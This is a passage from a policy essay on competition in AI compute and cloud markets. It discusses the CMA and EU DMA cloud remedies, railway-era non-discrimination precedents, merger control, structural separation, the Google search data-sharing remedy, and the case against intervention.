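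Critics objected that these promises are not binding. Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, noted that the board had passed over the designations its own investigation recommended, and Tech Policy Press' *How the UK Retreated on Cloud* concluded that the board "blinked". But the companies acted quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, reported in October that both had dropped the switching fees and begun linking their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wants logins and software to move more easily between clouds. It began collecting evidence on both in November (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). It plans another review in spring 2027 and could still open a full investigation.

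The EU went further on 8 December 2026, when the Commission named AWS and Microsoft's Azure as the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the DMA. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives their size, long lead and proprietary technology as reasons, and adds that investment in AI reinforces customers' dependence on them. Both companies have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide revenue if they don't.

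The designation may change less than the size of the fines suggests. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, identifies two duties that fit cloud services well. Gatekeepers must let customers switch between software products that run on their clouds, and must let them move data out continuously and in real time. Few of the other duties were written with cloud computing in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the DMA suits it. The decision also leaves out Google's cloud, the third largest.

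Switching rules mainly give existing cloud customers more control, because a company that can leave cheaply is less exposed to a price rise or a change of terms. The rules do much less for a startup that needs its first large cloud contract. The CMA's inquiry was also mostly about ordinary cloud services. It found that AI chips were not a substitute for these services, and that a small number of customers, mainly model developers, were renting the chips.

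### A duty to treat customers alike

Customers who can leave a provider still need another one willing to serve them. A non-discrimination duty would require infrastructure owners to offer comparable customers comparable terms. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American telecoms regulator, argues for such a duty in Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025). He was writing after OpenAI's Sarah Friar suggested that the government might guarantee financing for AI infrastructure, a suggestion she later softened.

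Wheeler cites the railways as a precedent. In the 1860s the American government gave railway companies land and cheap 30-year loans. Many small towns then had a single line, and shipping goods a short distance to the nearest city could cost twice as much per unit of weight as shipping them farther on a route where railways competed. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission and banned "undue or unreasonable preference". Wheeler thinks AI infrastructure built with public money should come with the same rule from the start.

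He also describes computing capacity as "non-rivalrous", like a data file that many people can use at once. This is wrong and weakens the argument, because an hour of chip time used by one customer is unavailable to everyone else. Railways had the same problem with coal wagons, and when wagons ran short, the railways divided them among mines according to each mine's rated capacity. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld an ICC order that made a railway include the wagons it used for its own fuel in this division. The equivalent rule for computing would count the chips that Google keeps for Gemini.

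Rationing chips in proportion to requests would give a newcomer little. If customers ask for 96,000 chips at a site that has 24,000, each gets a quarter of its request. A frontier developer that asked for 20,000 gets 5,000, and a startup that asked for 64 gets 16. The developer can still train a large model, but 16 chips are enough only to run one or adapt a small one. Customers would also soon start requesting four times as many chips as they need, to offset the cut.

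A rule against discrimination would not necessarily help startups if a provider sets the same demanding terms for everyone. Microsoft, for example, required every customer to rent at least 1,000 Blackwell chips for a year. To help startups, the rule would have to limit minimum orders and deposits, and it would then resemble a requirement to reserve capacity, which a government could ask for in return for land or tax relief.

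Current law provides little basis for such a duty. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not generally oblige a firm to deal with its rivals. European courts have usually asked whether what a rival wants is indispensable. That would be hard to show for compute, since more than 100 firms sell it. The DMA requires fair and non-discriminatory terms, but only from app stores, search engines and social networks. A government could most easily impose the duty as a condition of a subsidy or loan guarantee, as Wheeler suggests.

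Rules on access have a mixed record. Courts weakened the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), America's railway regulator, in its first two decades, until Congress strengthened it in 1906. The ICC later kept some railway rates from falling and limited competition from road haulage, and Congress freed most rail rates in 1980. More recently, a 1996 law made America's local phone companies lease parts of their networks to rivals at prices based on cost. By the end of 2004 the rivals served nearly a fifth of the country's phone lines, but an appeals court struck down important parts of the rules that year. The telecoms regulator then phased out the cheapest kind of leasing, and AT&T, one of its largest users, stopped seeking new household customers. Many of the rivals kept their access only while the price was regulated.

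Microsoft's software pricing is a clearer case of discrimination. The CMA found that Microsoft charged AWS and Google more for some of its programs than it charged some of its own cloud customers, which made those programs more expensive to run on its rivals' clouds. In October 2026 the CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in business software, including Windows and Office, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. According to Stanciuc, the regulator will also check whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. That freedom could help a small company that sells AI software to offices more than a right to rent chips would.

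### Partnerships, mergers and separation

A compute supplier has less reason to discriminate among its customers if it has no stake in any of them. Merger control can stop a cloud company or chip maker from acquiring such a stake. American law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and this applies to purchases of suppliers and customers. In December 2021 the FTC used this law to challenge Nvidia's proposed $40 billion purchase of Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's rivals depend on. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

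Deals between cloud companies and AI developers are harder to challenge because they often aren't outright purchases. EU merger rules generally require a change of control. British rules require only "material influence", but even they have covered few of these deals. In 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and had not gained control since, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA could not review Amazon's investment in Anthropic because Anthropic's British business was too small. It treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

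The OECD reports little enforcement in AI compute so far, and warns that firms may extend their power through partnerships and mass hiring that fall below the thresholds for notifying a merger. In December 2025, for example, Nvidia reportedly paid about $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a rival chip designer. It also hired Groq's founder but did not buy the company. The OECD suggests that authorities make merger rules flexible enough to cover purchases of young competitors, and examine partnerships between firms at different levels of the supply chain.

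Structural separation would go further and bar a cloud company from developing models or owning shares in a firm that does. In 1906 Congress imposed a similar rule on railways, barring them from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because railways that owned coal mines could favour their own coal. Three years later the Supreme Court decided that a railway could still carry coal from a separate company whose shares it owned. A modern law with the same gap would cover Google's Gemini but not Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

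Separation can also raise prices, because the cloud company and the developers would each add a margin. The table uses the same demand as the earlier pricing examples and a cost of $2 per unit.

| Market | Price to customers |
|---|---|
| One firm owns both cloud and model | $6.00 |
| One cloud and one separate developer | $8.00 |
| One cloud and nine separate developers | $6.40 |
| Clouds that charge only their costs, and nine developers | $2.80 |

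If there is only one cloud, separating it from its AI developer raises the price customers pay, even when nine developers compete, because the cloud raises its price to developers from $2 to $6. Prices fall substantially only when clouds compete as well, and separation does not create new clouds. Lower prices are therefore a weak reason for separation. A better reason is that a developer would no longer have to rent from a company that competes with it and may see its confidential plans.

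Separation would be harder for some firms than for others. Amazon could sell its Anthropic shares without rebuilding anything, while Google designs its chips, data centres and models together and would lose some of the savings from doing so. A complete ban on cloud companies investing in AI developers would also prevent small developers from getting compute the way OpenAI and Anthropic did. Limiting the terms of a deal would do less harm. An authority could allow the investment but forbid exclusivity and priority access to scarce chips, and require the cloud company to keep its partner's information from its own model team.

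### Sharing data: the Google search case

The best example of compulsory data sharing comes from web search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolisation, partly by paying Apple and others to make it their default search engine. These payments kept users, and the data they would have produced, from rivals. The American government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and share much of its data. In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale but required Google to share some of the data, and he issued the final judgment that December.

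Google has to give "qualified competitors" a one-time copy of basic information about the web pages in its index. It also has to share some of the search and click data it uses to rank results, but not its algorithms or advertising data. For a limited period, it has to sell these competitors search results on ordinary commercial terms, so that they can answer users' searches while they build their own systems. To qualify, a company must show that it plans to compete in search, meet security standards and pose no risk to national security. A technical committee advises on the security standards and on how to protect users' privacy.

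AI developers could be among the main beneficiaries of the remedy. At a hearing in 2025, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search results and Google had refused. He also said that OpenAI was years away from answering 80% of searches with its own technology. The remedy could therefore help a company that is new to search but already an incumbent in AI, while offering nothing to the company that summarises hospital letters.

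Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Judge Mehta to pause the data sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department and most of the states that had joined its case appealed the next month, seeking a stronger remedy. By then more than five years had passed since the government sued, and the appeals court could still narrow or cancel the remedy, so a startup would be unwise to base its plans on getting the data.

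Another difficulty is that the data rivals most need can be the hardest to share without exposing users. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) already requires Google to share search data with rival search engines, after removing personal information. Google left out rare searches, since an unusual query can reveal who typed it. But small search engines most need help with rare searches, because they have seen few of them. DuckDuckGo, a rival that wants the data, complained in 2024 that the set would omit about 99% of distinct queries. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share and whether providers of AI chatbots qualify to receive it.

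Applying the same remedy to feedback from AI agents would be riskier, because the records contain customers' source code, contracts and sometimes medical details. It would be safer to let each customer take their own records to another developer. European data protection law already gives individuals such a right over much of their personal data, and the DMA's portability duty will give AWS and Azure customers a similar one. This would make it easier for users to leave a service like ChatGPT that remembers them, but a newcomer could learn from the records of millions of users only if millions chose to transfer them.

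### Full data centres and empty ones

A cloud company's incentive to favour an AI developer it partly owns changes with the supply of compute. Suppose a startup that competes with the developer wants to rent chips from the cloud company. The contract would earn the cloud company $8 million, while refusing it would raise the developer's profit by $30 million. If the cloud company owns 15% of the developer, it would gain $4.5 million by refusing but lose $8 million, so it accepts the contract. It would refuse only if it owned more than about 27%.

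In a shortage, a cloud company loses nothing by refusing a startup, because another customer would rent the same chips at the same price. Even a 1% stake in one of the startup's rivals is then a reason to refuse. Limits on partnerships therefore matter most when compute is scarce, though a cloud company with no such stake would still tend to choose the customer with the largest and safest contract.

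| Lever | When compute is scarce | When compute is plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Easier switching | Weak, because other providers are full | Strong, because providers compete for customers who can leave |
| Equal treatment | Spreads the shortage, but in small lots | Rarely needed, since owners want tenants |
| Limits on partnerships and integration | Strongest, because favouring a partner is free | Weaker, because refusing a customer costs money |
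| Data sharing | Helps firms that already have chips | Helps more firms, because more can train on the data |

Competition rules are hard to time because the rental market can turn within months. The CMA's cloud inquiry took almost two years and finished during the 2025 glut. AWS and Microsoft announced their voluntary steps in the shortage that followed, when customers had few alternatives. The EU's ban on switching charges also takes effect while rents are high. It will be more useful if supply catches up with demand, and since it would already be in force, it could affect a glut from the start.

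### The case against intervention

The strongest evidence against new rules comes from the market for AI models. The number of developers has risen several times over since 2024, token prices fell steeply in 2026, and customers often move to a better model when one appears. A regulator that had fixed the terms of competition in 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead, would probably have designed them around a lead that soon shrank. The case for leaving the market alone is weaker in cloud computing. The CMA acknowledged that some cloud prices had fallen and that AWS had lost share, but it found that other prices had risen and that the two leaders were likely to stay ahead. It calculated that if prices were 5% too high, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

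Rules may also deter investment, especially if they fix prices. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million to build and run, and earns $150 million if demand is strong or $70 million if it is weak. At even odds the expected income is $110 million, so it is worth building. If a regulator caps income at the $100 million cost when demand is strong, the expected income falls to $85 million and nobody builds it. Limiting contract length or deposits would deter investment much less, because the owner can still charge the market price. Some deterrence might be useful if the race model from the Bank for International Settlements is right and firms are building too much, but discouraging new capacity would be awkward in a year when customers can't find chips.

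Data sharing carries privacy and security risks even when the recipients are careful. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and within days reporters had identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified that the government's proposed data sharing would amount to giving away Google's search business. Mehta addressed both concerns in part by limiting the data and screening the recipients. But Microsoft or OpenAI can meet audit and security requirements more easily than a startup with ten people, so stricter safeguards will reduce the number of newcomers that receive the data.

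A different objection is that competition shrinks the profits a government could tax. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, models how productive AI would have to be for the state to fund a transfer to the public worth 11% of American output, about the size of a basic income. If the state captures about 15% of the income from AI, the share the model assumes for today, AI would have to make automated tasks roughly five to seven times as productive as they are now. If the state captures 33%, about 3.2 times would be enough. Market concentration also lowers the required productivity because it leaves more profit to tax. Nayebi stresses that this is a point about public budgets, not an argument for monopoly.

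In the pricing example, at a cost of $2, total profit is $16 with one seller and $5.76 with nine. A government that takes a third of the profit gets $5.33 from the monopoly and $1.92 from the nine competitors. It would have to take 93% of the competitors' profit to raise as much as it does from the monopoly. However, customers gain almost $18 from competition, far more than the $3.41 the government loses.

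That gain goes to people and companies that buy AI, in proportion to how much they use it. A worker who loses a job to AI and buys few tokens may get very little of it, and there is less tax revenue to pay for help. Nayebi suggests that governments open up concentrated markets and, at the same time, build other public claims on AI income, for example by owning shares, as Singapore's and Abu Dhabi's state funds do. Such a fund would gain most from the profits that competition policy is meant to reduce, so a government that relied on it for income would have a reason to be less strict with the firms whose shares it held.
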